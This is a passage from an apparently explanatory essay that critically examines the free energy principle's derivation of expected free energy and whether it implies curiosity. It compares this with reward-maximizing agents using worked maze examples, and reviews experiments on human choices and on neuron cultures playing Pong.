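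Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl and his co-authors by ruling out circulating flow that couples a system's sensory states to its active ones. A system in a steady state can have circulating flow, as evenly mixed coffee does when someone keeps stirring it. Miguel Aguilera and co-workers then tested the requirements in simple linear systems and reported in 2022 that they hold only for a narrow range of parameters. The systems that qualified lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting that living things normally have.

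*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by describing whole paths through time. Someone who knows the gate's complete history knows whether the salt moved, and learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The same holds for any system in which inside and outside never influence each other directly and the random disturbances to each part are independent. The path version also doesn't require a steady state, which no animal strictly has, since animals age and die. It assumes only that the laws of motion stay the same over the period of interest.

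But this version represents a path by the system's position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment. This representation is exact for linear dynamics, but for nonlinear dynamics it is accurate only over short times, and planning often concerns longer ones. The inference reading also requires that different blanket paths lead to different internal paths, so that the internal paths can encode a distinct belief for each blanket path. For nonlinear systems, Friston and colleagues support this only with the general observation that many maps between spaces of paths have this property.

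In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and co-workers objected on more philosophical grounds that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that further argument is needed to show that it corresponds to a real boundary such as a membrane. Friston and colleagues explain in the path paper that they start from blankets because they have only a probabilistic description of the system, in which statistical independence is the only way to separate a thing from its surroundings. This gives a reason for their definition, but it doesn't show that the things the definition picks out are organisms.

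### Preferences taken from behaviour

If these problems can be solved, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer a short derivation of expected free energy in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They claim that any behaviour that meets physically sound assumptions about large biological agents "canonically integrates exploration and exploitation".

They begin with a probability distribution P over everything the agent and its surroundings might do. Let s be the external path, o the agent's path of observations and a its future course of action. All probabilities are conditional on what the agent has done and observed so far, but the formulas here omit this conditioning.

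Da Costa and colleagues interpret two parts of P psychologically. The agent's predictions are P(s,o|a), the probabilities of external events and observations when it takes action a. Its preferences are P(s,o), the probabilities of the same things with the action averaged out:

P(s,o) = Σ_a P(a) P(s,o|a)

These preferences are the system's own statistics. Whatever usually happens around an agent, given how it usually behaves, counts as what the agent prefers. Junker and colleagues imagined an agent that prefers red but lives where everything is blue. Such an agent cannot exist in this derivation, because an agent that always sees blue prefers blue.

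Expected free energy then follows from Bayes' rule, with E for the average over P(s,o|a):

G(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s,o)]

= E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s) − ln P(o|s)]

= −ln P(a) + E[ln P(a|s) − ln P(o|s)]

The last step uses the fact that P(s|a)/P(s) equals P(a|s)/P(a). The term −ln P(a) is the surprise of the action itself, which is low if the system is likely to take it. The remaining average compares how predictable the action is from the external path with how predictable the observations are. When these match, it vanishes and

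G(a) = −ln P(a)

The most probable action is then always the one with the lowest expected free energy.

This avoids Millidge and colleagues' objection that G is not generally an upper bound on expected surprise. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues agree that G is not a bound. They identify it with the improbability of a course of action (which physicists would call its "action"). But if G is only another name for that improbability, then saying that an agent minimizes G means that it does what it is most likely to do.

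### How predictable must the agent be?

A precise agent is one whose actions are as predictable from the external states as its observations are. The strictest definition requires external events to determine both completely. Da Costa and colleagues use this definition, as does *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022), which contains an earlier version of the derivation. Both works justify it on the grounds that people, unlike small particles buffeted by random collisions, are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

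Friston and colleagues respond to the objection that neurons are noisy by arguing that the noise averages out over thousands of neurons. They point to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, where averaging several trials gives a stable response. But an animal has to act on single trials, and the variation that averaging removes may determine what it does.

Predictability doesn't separate living things from other large objects either, since a planet responds to the forces on it at least as reliably as a person does. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption depends on describing the environment in enough detail, but they maintain that such a description always exists for agents that obey classical mechanics.

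In an appendix, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the unwanted average is zero for a precise agent. If the external path s determines both o and a, then P(o|s) and P(a|s) are 1 for the o and a that occur, so their logarithms are zero. The proof covers only cases in which the possible paths can be counted, such as a finite set of states over discrete time steps. They expect it to extend to continuous paths but leave this for future work.

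They don't mention that the same lemma makes ambiguity zero for every action of an agent that meets the strict definition. If the external path determines the observations, knowing the path leaves no uncertainty about them, so expected free energy consists of risk alone. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because what they see there will be easier to interpret. For an agent that meets the strict definition, ambiguity is zero on both dark and lit pavement, so this preference for the light can't come from the ambiguity term.

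Friston and colleagues appear to use a weaker condition. They require the uncertainty about actions, given the external path, to equal the uncertainty about observations. This could hold even if neither were zero. But they obtain the equality by letting the random disturbances to the agent's own states shrink to nothing. An agent with no such disturbances and a known starting state can respond to a given external path in only one way, so both uncertainties are zero here as well.

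The algebra would also work for a less predictable agent, as long as each course of action corresponds to exactly one path of observations once the external path is known. Suppose the outside world never varies, and an agent stays in a dark room 90% of the time and otherwise walks into the light. It sees darkness if it stays and light if it leaves. Risk is zero for both actions, because neither changes anything outside. Ambiguity, calculated as −ln P(o|s), is 0.105 nats for staying and 2.303 nats for leaving, which are also the surprises of the two actions.

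So the lit room has the higher ambiguity, although an agent that walks into it knows exactly what it will see. The lit room is "ambiguous" only because the agent seldom goes there. Friston and colleagues use a dark room as their example of high ambiguity and conclude that paths into dark rooms should be very improbable, though they add that risk also limits how far an agent reduces ambiguity. This agent satisfies their equation even though it spends most of its time in the dark.

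Matching the two uncertainties on average would not be enough. Suppose an agent turns left 90% of the time and, independently, the weather is dry 90% of the time. Its actions and its observations of the weather are equally uncertain, but both turns have the same G, 0.325 nats, while the surprise is 0.105 nats for turning left and 2.303 nats for turning right. G then equals the average surprise of the actions but does not predict which turn the agent will take.

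### An incurious agent that fits the formula

We can test the claim that precise agents explore by imagining a precise agent that rarely does. Suppose there are 100 equally likely external paths. The agent stays in a dark room on 99 of them and leaves on the other one. The external path also determines what the agent sees, so the agent is precise in the strictest sense.

If the agent stays, the external path must be one of 99, each with probability 1/99. In the agent's preferences, each has probability 1/100. The risk of staying is therefore ln(100/99), or 0.01 nats. If the agent leaves, only one path is possible, and the risk is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Ambiguity is zero for both actions, so G equals the risk. The two values are −ln 0.99 and −ln 0.01, as the derivation predicts.

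This agent minimizes expected free energy by staying in the dark. It might seem that leaving scores badly only because there is little to discover outside. But suppose instead that there are 1,000 equally likely external paths. The agent stays on 990 of them, and on the other ten it leaves and sees something different each time. Before it looks, it can't tell which of the ten it is on. Afterwards it can, so it gains ln 10, or 2.30 nats of information. With 10,000 paths, of which 100 lead outside to 100 different sights, it gains twice as much. The scores in nats are:

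| Action | Minus pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Leave, with ten possible sights | 6.91 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Leave, with 100 possible sights | 9.21 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Doubling the information does not change G. As the number of possible sights grows, each becomes rarer in the agent's overall statistics, which determine its preferences. The loss of pragmatic value exactly cancels the gain in epistemic value. The same cancellation stopped the linear Gaussian agents from exploring, and it happens here for every agent that meets the strict definition.

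If we reverse the numbers, so that the agent leaves on 99 of the 100 paths, G is 0.01 for leaving and 4.6 for staying. The formula fits both agents equally well. It would also fit a precise agent that refused to open its medical letters because it didn't want to know the results. Opening a letter would have a high expected free energy because the agent almost never does it.

### Do agents "canonically" explore?

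Da Costa and colleagues show that one can describe a precise agent's behaviour as minimizing risk plus ambiguity. They present this as a universal framework, in which any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. But because the framework can describe every such agent, including incurious ones, it can't show that agents must explore.

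They also argue that expected free energy makes ad hoc exploration bonuses unnecessary, because it already combines exploration and exploitation. Nobody has to choose how strong the preferences are relative to the value of information, but that is because the derivation takes the preferences from the agent's behaviour. If the agent never explores, the derivation will give it preferences strong enough to outweigh whatever it could have learned.

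In simulations, Da Costa and colleagues let the designer specify preferences separately from predictions, requiring only that the two models agree where they overlap. Modellers normally use active inference this way, and the resulting agent can be curious. But the derivation no longer guarantees that the expected free energy, G, equals the surprise of an action.

Suppose a rat can go left, which leads to cheese half the time, or right, which never does. It can see whether it has found cheese, so only risk matters. If its designer gives cheese a preferred probability of 0.9, G is 0.51 nats for going left and 2.30 for going right. If these were the surprises of the two actions, their probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.10, which don't add up to one. The derivation doesn't apply to this rat because it requires the rat's preferences to be an average of what its actions bring about, and no mixture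 of the two routes produces cheese 90% of the time.

Modellers usually rescale such numbers to add up to one, or have the agent take the action with the lowest score. Either rule may work well, but the modeller has added it to the physics. The same is true of any exploration that results from the preferences the designer chose.

A defender could reply that real agents have coarse models of their surroundings, in which observations remain ambiguous even if the full physical description determines them. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish an agent's representations from external states, but they leave representations out of their paper. A coarse model may also break the equality the derivation depends on. If a modeller treats all 1,000 external paths of the dark-room agent as a single state, G for leaving is 6.91 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001, but the agent actually leaves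 ten times as often.

The derivation's empirical content therefore lies in its assumptions. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) similarly considers the free energy principle as a whole falsifiable, if at all, only insofar as its postulates refer to particular empirical phenomena. Researchers could test whether an animal's actions are as predictable from its surroundings as its observations are. A positive result would imply that the animal minimizes G in this sense, but not that it seeks information.

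### Which systems plan?

Advocates of the physical approach don't claim that everything with a boundary makes plans. In the path paper, Friston and colleagues sort "particles", their term for anything with internal states behind a Markov blanket, by three properties:

| Property | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active states, through which the inside can affect the outside | Active | Inert |
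| Random disturbances to the particle's own states | Dissipative | Conservative |
| Active states that influence internal states directly | Ordinary | Strange |

An inert particle may have internal states that track the outside, but nobody could observe this, because those states affect nothing beyond the blanket. Friston and colleagues give the example of a black hole's interior. They restrict claims about mind to active particles and argue that this keeps their theory from attributing minds to everything.

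Expected free energy enters with particles that are both active and conservative, the precise agents of the other papers. Friston and colleagues say these particles appear to maximize information gain while minimizing cost, defined as the surprise of what they sense. The word "appear" matters because an observer can't see behind the blanket and so, in their account, can say only that the particle's internal states look as if they were inferring what lies outside.

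Strange particles are conservative particles whose actions affect their internal states only through the senses. One example would be a brain that learned where its arm was only by seeing and feeling it. Such a particle has to infer its own actions along with the rest of the world, so it looks as if it has beliefs about what it is doing. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be the right kind of particle for describing sentient behaviour.

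A system can do a lot without planning. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* includes a simulated arm that writes shapes resembling the letters "j" and "a". Its generative model predicts that a succession of points will attract its finger, in a rhythm taken from predator-prey equations. The arm moves to reduce the difference between its predicted and actual sensations, without ever comparing possible futures. Friston and colleagues think this is incomplete as an account of sentient behaviour, and they bring in expected free energy to describe how precise particles behave over longer periods.

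The classification rules out many objects, but the remaining ones need not be curious. Whether a particle is strange depends on how its parts influence each other, not on how often it seeks information. The agent that stays in the dark on 99 external paths out of 100 could still be a strange particle, if it learned of its own movements only through its senses. It would appear to infer its own actions, but it would nearly always infer that it was staying where it was.

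## Does a reward-maximizing agent explore just as well?

Even if no law of physics makes agents explore, expected free energy could be the better objective for building agents that do. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. Its engineers have long added bonuses for novelty or surprise. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues use a maze to illustrate their claim that expected free energy makes these bonuses unnecessary.

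### Three agents in a 1,000-dollar maze

The maze has the same four places as the rat's. For each time step, the agent gains 1,000 dollars in one upper arm and loses 1,000 dollars in the other. The middle and the bottom pay nothing, and the cue at the bottom always shows which arm pays. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. Unlike the rat, it can leave an arm after trying it.

| Agent | First move | Winnings in dollars | Average |
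|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Cue | 1,000 for certain | 1,000 |
| Reward plus information gain | Cue or either arm, at random | 2,000, 1,000 or 0, equally likely | 1,000 |
| Reward only | Any of the four places, at random | The same if it leaves the middle, otherwise 1,000, 0 or −1,000 | 750 |

The reward-only agent does worst because it scores each move by the reward it expects from that move alone. All four places have an expected reward of zero, so a quarter of the time it stays in the middle, learns nothing and has to guess again.

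A reward maximizer doesn't have to be this short-sighted. The Bayes-optimal policy is the rule that maximizes expected total reward while allowing for everything the agent may learn later. "Policy" here means a rule that chooses an action for each belief, not a fixed sequence of actions. If b is the agent's belief and a an action, the rule picks the action with the highest value:

Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|b,a) V(b_o), where V(b) = max_a Q(b,a)

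R(b,a) is the immediate reward the agent expects, b_o is its belief after observation o, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent chooses its best next action separately for each observation it might get, so the formula already includes the benefit of learning.

With two moves and no discounting, a Bayes-optimal agent in the 1,000-dollar maze expects:

- 0 dollars if it stays, because it will have to guess on the second move.
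- 1,000 dollars if it reads the cue, because it will then go to the right arm.
- 1,000 dollars if it enters an arm, because it will end with either 2,000 or 0.

So it leaves the middle to find out where the money is, without any bonus. But it has no preference between the cue and an arm, whereas most people choose the cue.

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues describe a similar game in which players can't leave an arm. They say it is "engineered to confound" agents that follow Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this is true only of sequences fixed in advance. In their simulations, the reward is worth 2, the shock −2, and the cue is right 95% of the time. An agent that waits for the cue before choosing an arm can expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, while one that stays or enters an arm at once can expect 0. A Bayes-optimal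 agent therefore prefers the cue. The paper's comparison agent, which lacks epistemic value, looks only one move ahead.

### Does expected free energy choose the safe route?

Da Costa and colleagues give the log preferences as 1,000 for the winning arm, −1,000 for the losing arm and 0 elsewhere, so an even gamble between the arms averages 0, the same as the cue. These values don't support their explanation that the active inference agent prefers the cue because an arm might bring a large loss.

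If these preferences apply to what the agent observes, the cue and the arms each have an epistemic value of 0.693 nats and the same expected free energy. The active inference agent should then behave exactly like the one that maximizes reward plus information gain. The paper applies the preferences to hidden states instead, which gives all four places the same expected free energy. Risk is the same in each, and ambiguity is zero because an agent that knew where the money was could predict what it would see anywhere.

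According to the paper, small changes to the rewards would also make the other two agents behave like the active inference agent. If the middle costs 1 dollar and the loss counts as 1,001, an agent that looks one move ahead expects −1 from staying, −0.50 from an arm and 0 from the cue, so it reads the cue. For a Bayes-optimal agent, the larger loss alone is enough, because it lowers the value of an arm to 999.50 dollars.

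Da Costa and colleagues object that nobody can say whether the loss should count as 1,001 or 1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is difficult in complex environments. But using expected free energy also requires choosing a preference strength. Economists also have a standard way to represent dislike of risk, by making each extra dollar matter less than the one before. An agent that maximizes the average square root of its winnings values the cue at 31.6 and an arm at 22.4, so it takes the safe route without any change to the payments.

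### Exploring only when it should pay

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a reward of 21 per meal, or lose 5 by travelling to a bush that has a 10% chance of being a richer source of food. If a rich bush gives 100 per meal, a poor one gives nothing, and the trip back also loses 5, then the caterpillar's expected total reward over nine time steps is 189 if it stays and 183.9 if it tries the bush. Over ten steps, the totals are 210 and 212.8. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore explores if it has at least ten steps to live. With fewer, it stays on the weed and may never learn whether the bush is rich.

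Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in expected reward that it brings to a Bayes-optimal agent. Finding that a section of a maze is empty has value by this measure because it shortens the search, but watching a television programme has none if nothing in it helps the agent get more reward.

Most practical reinforcement learning algorithms don't calculate this value, so Da Costa and colleagues are right that engineers have had to add something. A poorly chosen bonus can trap an agent in front of a flickering screen. Lidayan and colleagues prove that one kind of bonus never changes which way of learning is best. It has the form

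F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h and h′ are everything the agent has experienced before and after a step, and φ scores how desirable that is.

To see why this is safe, let φ be minus the rat's remaining uncertainty about which of the two pictures is in the box, and let γ be 0.9. An agent that looks at once gets a bonus of 0.693. An agent that never looks gets 0.0693 on every step, which also adds up to 0.693 after discounting. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to look early without changing which choice is best. Epistemic value can change which choice is best, because it gives 0.693 for looking and nothing for not looking.

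### What the information bonus makes up for

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares expected free energy with the Bayes-optimal policy. Standard expected free energy scores open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that can't change in response to later observations. A Bayes-optimal plan is closed-loop because it specifies what to do after each possible observation.

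Wei adds an open-loop agent that seeks only reward. This agent learns from observations as it acts, but always plans as if it had nothing more to learn. In the 1,000-dollar maze, it expects 0 dollars from any pair of moves, while the closed-loop agent expects 1,000. The difference is the value of information, in a sense Wei adapts from the decision theorist Ronald Howard.

Expected free energy keeps the open-loop plan but adds a reward for information gain, which partly makes up for what the plan leaves out. Wei expresses this as limits on regret, the expected discounted reward that an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one:

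Regret of the open-loop agent ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR·I/(1−γ)²

Regret of the expected free energy agent ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR·I/(1−γ)² − (C+1)I/(1−γ)

R is the largest reward in absolute value, and I is the average information gain per step along the Bayes-optimal agent's path. ε measures how much the Bayes-optimal agent's actions differ in value from those the open-loop agent would choose. C limits how much more often the other agents can encounter a situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does.

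The result needs several assumptions:

- The agents know how their environment works, update their beliefs exactly, and share one reward, the log preferred probability of what they observe.
- C is finite.
- Along the Bayes-optimal agent's path, an observation raises expected pragmatic value by at least as much, on average, as it reduces the information left to gain.
- ε is no larger for the expected free energy agent than for the open-loop agent.
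- Every action yields at least 2 nats of information, in every situation that any of the three agents reaches.

The assumption about ε presupposes part of what a comparison should establish. Wei considers it reasonable because the information bonus should make the agent act more like the Bayes-optimal one. The 2-nat requirement is very demanding. It amounts to learning, on every step, which of about seven equally likely possibilities is true, whereas the 1,000-dollar maze offers 0.693 nats in total. Wei needs the requirement because the proof replaces √(2I) with I, which is valid only when I is at least 2. Wei points out that in many environments the hidden information soon runs out, and the three policies then differ little.

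Wei also calls the limits conservative. If γ is 0.9, C is 2, R is 10 and I is 2, the limit without the ε term is 5,400 for the open-loop agent and 5,340 for the expected free energy agent. But with rewards between −10 and 10, no agent's total can fall more than 200 below another's, so neither limit rules out any possible loss. A smaller upper limit on an agent's loss also doesn't prove that the agent loses less. The analysis explains well what the bonus is for, but it is only weak evidence of how well the bonus works.

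### Strong preferences and two ways of planning

If an agent's preferences are proportional to e^(λR), where λ is its preference strength, Wei shows that it in effect maximizes

reward + information gain/λ

As λ grows, the information term vanishes and only reward-seeking is left. What this does to the agent depends on how it plans.

Suppose the middle of the 1,000-dollar maze pays 1 dollar per step, and preferences apply to what the agent observes. At a preference strength of one nat per dollar, a standard active inference agent gives staying for both moves a score of 2. A plan with one move in the middle scores 1.693, and making both moves elsewhere scores at most 1.386, even though an open-loop plan counts the same 0.693 nats again on the second move. The agent therefore stays and collects 2 dollars. It finds the larger reward only if its preferences are weak enough. At half a nat per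 dollar, for example, staying scores only 1, so the agent leaves and wins 1,000 dollars on average.

The recursive score in *Sophisticated Inference* removes this problem, because the agent works out what it might observe, how its beliefs would change, and what it would then do. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, report that when states are hidden, the standard scheme can produce reward-optimal actions when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. The sophisticated scheme can produce them for any finite number of steps. When preference strength is high, an agent using the sophisticated scheme goes to the cue for the same reason as the Bayes-optimal agent.

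In one simulation, Friston and colleagues gave the cue a penalty of 1 nat, more than the 0.693 nats of information it could provide. A rat that planned one move ahead stayed in the middle in every trial. A sophisticated rat that planned two moves ahead read the cue until trial 12, by which time it had learned that the reward was always on the left.

### Why sophisticated agents can learn too much

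A sophisticated agent already counts the reward that information will bring. Wei points out that adding information gain to that reward moves the agent away from the Bayes-optimal policy again, so it may collect too much information.

Suppose the rat knows where the reward is, hasn't yet looked in the box with the picture, and has two moves. The reward is worth 3 per step and doesn't depend on the picture. A Bayes-optimal rat goes straight to the reward. At a preference strength of 0.2, a sophisticated active inference rat values each step at the reward at 0.6 and seeing the picture at 0.693, so it looks in the box first and gives up a step at the reward. At full strength it ignores the box, though it would still look if looking reduced its reward by only 0.5.

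Not all extra checking has this effect. If entering an arm will reveal where the reward is, reading the cue once more beforehand doesn't increase the total information the rat gains. The bonus distorts a sophisticated agent's choices when it rewards information the agent would not otherwise get.

When an agent cares only about reward, knowing more never lowers its expected reward. Wei raises the less obvious problem that an agent seeking information gain may do well by staying ignorant or becoming ignorant again, because information gain tends to be largest when the agent is uncertain. Suppose a lever beside the rat's 90% reliable cue moves the reward to a random arm and updates the cue to match. Each pull lets the rat gain another 0.368 nats from the cue. If its preference for the reward were weak enough, the rat would keep pulling the lever and never go to the reward. Wei mentions an older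 approach, active sensing, which rewards an agent for being certain rather than for becoming more certain, so the agent would not pull the lever.

When reading the cue carried no penalty, the sophisticated rat kept reading it until trial 16, and the rat that planned one move ahead stopped at trial 10. Friston and colleagues didn't run a reward maximizer that planned two moves ahead, so the comparison can't show whether the sophisticated rat's extra visits were worthwhile.

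A rat with five actions in a maze of 64 locations faces about 10 billion possible paths over four moves. Friston and colleagues reduce this to several hundred by dropping unlikely branches, but an agent that plans for reward alone can do the same. An information bonus saves computation only when it replaces closed-loop planning, as it does in the standard version of active inference.

### How much curiosity is enough?

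Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, ask when an agent that chooses one experiment at a time will both learn the truth and perform well. Their agent picks the query x with the highest value of

β·I(x) − E[h(y)]

I(x) is the expected information gain, and h(y) is the agent's estimate of how far an outcome y falls short of the best one. The curiosity coefficient β works like the inverse of preference strength, so a larger β gives information more weight.

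Their main condition, sufficient curiosity, requires β to be at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available queries. Suppose query A costs 0.5 and yields 0.25 nats, while query B costs 0.1 and yields 0.01 nats. The ratios are 2 and 10, so β must be at least 2. At β = 2, A scores 0 and B scores −0.08, so the agent chooses A. At β = 1, A scores −0.25 and B scores −0.09, so the agent chooses B and gains only 0.01 nats.

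For learning, Li and colleagues also require a finite number H₀ for the agent's initial uncertainty and a gap of at least A between hypotheses. They then find that

T ≥ βH₀/(Aε)

queries are enough to bring the expected probability of the wrong hypotheses down to ε, with β and A at their largest and smallest values over the run. The proof guarantees this for at least one step among the first T.

The gap A is a difference in expected cost, and the true hypothesis has to predict lower costs than its rivals. This requirement excludes some questions that are easy to answer. If an instrument reads +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, a single reading may show which is true. But if both readings have the same cost, A is zero and the formula gives no finite number of queries.

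For performance, the theorem concerns a smooth unknown function that the agent models with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Observations have Gaussian noise, and the true cost can't change faster than L times the change in the outcome. The agent's cost estimate may be wrong by at most B_t at step t. With sufficient curiosity, total regret over T queries is then, with high probability, at most

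βρ + L(√ζ + √(2/π))·√(KTρ) + Σ B_t

where ρ is the most information that T queries can provide, ζ depends on T and the required level of confidence, and K depends on the noise.

Li and colleagues describe this as bounded cumulative regret, but the bound grows with T. Average regret per query goes to zero only if none of ρ, ζ and β grows too fast and the average of B_t goes to zero. If the cost estimate is always wrong by 0.1, the bound allows 0.1 of regret per query forever.

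Sufficient curiosity may also be hard to maintain. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, measurement noise keeps the expected cost of even the best query at about 0.04. Once no query offers more than 0.001 nats of information, the condition requires β to be at least 40, and the required β rises without limit as the remaining information shrinks. They suggest raising β when expected information gain is small, but elsewhere they recommend starting high and lowering it over time. Their theorem requires the higher β, although a lower one may work better in practice.

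They ran four tests:

- In a problem with six possible states and one informative action out of four, the agent learned reliably with enough curiosity.
- When they searched for the maximum of a curve with β between 0.3 and 6, low curiosity gave the least regret and high curiosity led to wasted queries.
- In simulated plumes of pollution, the agent needed a larger β when its sensors said less about the source, but too large a β made its estimates worse.
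- In a simulated power grid, regret levelled off only with enough curiosity, and a constant error in the cost estimate made it grow roughly in proportion to time.

These agents never plan beyond the next query, so they can't account for how they would use the answer. The results therefore support curiosity as a substitute for planning, as Wei's analysis does, but they include no comparison between the curious agent and a Bayes-optimal one.

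### Information that the agent will never use

In another of Friston and colleagues' simulations, a rat enters a maze of 64 locations, some of which give a mild shock. The rat dislikes shocks but doesn't know where they are, and it has no goal to reach. A curious rat visits nearly every location in 64 moves. A rat with no reward for information returns to its starting place after one move, having found it safe, and stays there. The curious rat learns much more about the maze, but it takes shocks to gain knowledge that cannot improve its situation, since it already had a safe place to stay.

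With its preference for the centre of the maze restored, the curious rat explored mainly the places that mattered for getting there, and after four visits it could plan the shortest safe path. A reward maximizer that planned far enough ahead would also have reason to explore those places, because what it learned would help it reach the centre.

A reward maximizer may also seek information without knowing exactly how it will use it. Suppose the rat with the box thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will later offer it a reward of 5 for naming the picture correctly. Looking raises its chance of answering correctly from 0.5 to 1, so looking is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25. Looking is worth nothing if the rat is certain that nobody will ask, so a reward maximizer can miss useful information when its model leaves out a future need. An active inference rat at full preference strength would give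 up as much as 0.69 of reward to see the picture, even if it were certain that nobody would ask.

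## What do experiments on people, cell cultures and artificial agents show?

Experiments can test two of the three claims that advocates of the free energy principle make. If expected free energy predicts people's choices better than rival theories do, this supports the claim that brains compute something like it. If an artificial agent does worse when engineers remove the epistemic term, this supports the advice to build agents with that term. Neither result would establish the third claim, that every self-organizing system is curious, because studies of volunteers or game-playing programs sample very few such systems.

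### Fitting models to people's choices

Researchers compare two theories of choice by calculating how probable each theory makes the choices people made, and penalizing theories with more adjustable parameters. Two theories can be hard to tell apart this way. The rat in the T-maze, choosing with probabilities proportional to e^−G, reads the cue 43% of the time. A rat that also looks one move ahead but lacks the epistemic term reads it 41% of the time, because the cue carries no penalty. One visit to the cue therefore favours the curious model by only 0.06 nats, and an experimenter would need more than 50 such visits to reach odds of 20 to 1. A reward maximizer that plans two moves ahead also prefers the cue, so visits to the cue are weak evidence against that model, no matter how many there are.

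Philipp Schwartenbeck and co-workers (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, gave people a series of choices between two options. A model that minimized surprise explained the choices better than one that maximized utility, because people tended to keep their options open. They kept them open even in a control task with no explicit utilities. But liking a variety of possible outcomes is different from wanting information, as the example of the rabbit with three favourite places showed.

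Eye movements give a more direct test, since people look at things largely to find out what is there. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (2018), Berk Mirza and co-workers asked volunteers to categorize simple scenes and modelled the order in which each person looked at the parts. They compared models with and without a reward for resolving uncertainty, and found substantial evidence for the reward. The models also had to include habits unrelated to gaining information, such as scanning from left to right as in reading. People who relied less on these habits categorized the scenes better.

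That comparison tested the model against much the same model with its curiosity removed. The result is good evidence that people look where they expect to learn something, but it can't show that they value information according to expected free energy, because information also has value in other theories.

Shuo Zhang and co-workers recorded brain activity with EEG while 25 people repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making under an active inference framework*, they report that active inference explained the choices better than reinforcement learning did. Activity over frontal, central and parietal regions correlated with how unfamiliar an option was, and frontal and central activity also correlated with how variable its payoffs were. The process theory predicts these correlations, but any brain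 that tracked uncertainty could produce them, however it used that information.

A comparison with reinforcement learning supports expected free energy in particular only if the rival agents explore well. Two simple methods explore well. One adds a bonus to the value of an uncertain option. The other, Thompson sampling, draws one guess at the payoffs from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it tries uncertain options more often without valuing information. Gershman's *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018) distinguished the two by their effects on people's choices. A bonus shifts choices towards the uncertain option, while sampling makes them less sensitive to the difference in average payoff. Gershman found both effects in two experiments, and a hybrid of the two methods fitted best. Expected free energy would have to fit people's choices better than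 a hybrid like this before a good fit supported its particular formula.

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019), by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, uses simulated agents to separate salience from novelty. Salience leads an agent to seek unambiguous observations, which reveal the hidden state. An agent driven by novelty learns how its world works by trying options with uncertain outcomes, as long as the outcomes can teach it something. The theory therefore predicts differences in behavior that an experimenter could use to tell the two kinds of curiosity apart, but the simulations are not evidence about people.

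### Neurons in a dish

In 2022, Brett Kagan and co-workers reported that cultures of neurons had learned to play a version of the video game Pong. They grew human or mouse cortical cells on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle. The culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball, and several seconds of stimulation at random places and times when it missed. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the cultures should hit the ball more often over time.

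The cultures improved within about five minutes of play, and those that received this feedback did better than cultures that received silence or no feedback. The paper's title made the stronger claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023, Fuat Balcı and co-workers published a reply objecting to the paper's claims of sentience and intelligence.

The experiment used unpredictable input as a punishment, so a culture that improved was avoiding something it couldn't predict. That fits the claim that neurons avoid surprise, but it doesn't test whether they seek information, because a culture could gain information only by playing. There was also nothing to learn from the random stimulation, so even a very curious agent would have had no reason to seek more of it. The two kinds of feedback differed in strength and duration as well as predictability, and the neurons may have responded to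 those differences.

A test of epistemic value would need something like the cue in the T-maze. Researchers could give the culture an action that produced no feedback but made the next signal about the ball more accurate. If cultures learned to take that action only when they were uncertain where the ball was, avoidance of noise would be a much less convincing explanation.

Takuya Isomura and co-workers (2023) tested a different part of the theory in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons with patterns that mixed two hidden sources. Over time, some neurons began to respond mainly to one source and others to the other. The researchers used a method that finds a generative model under which a network's activity and connections minimize variational free energy, and the model predicted how the connections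 would change. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's excitability disrupted its inference of the sources, much as a change in prior beliefs would.

This is stronger evidence than the Pong experiment in one respect, because the theory had to predict the course of learning quantitatively. However, the neurons' activity didn't affect the input they received. They had no policies to compare, so the experiment didn't involve expected free energy.

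### What early tests of artificial agents left out

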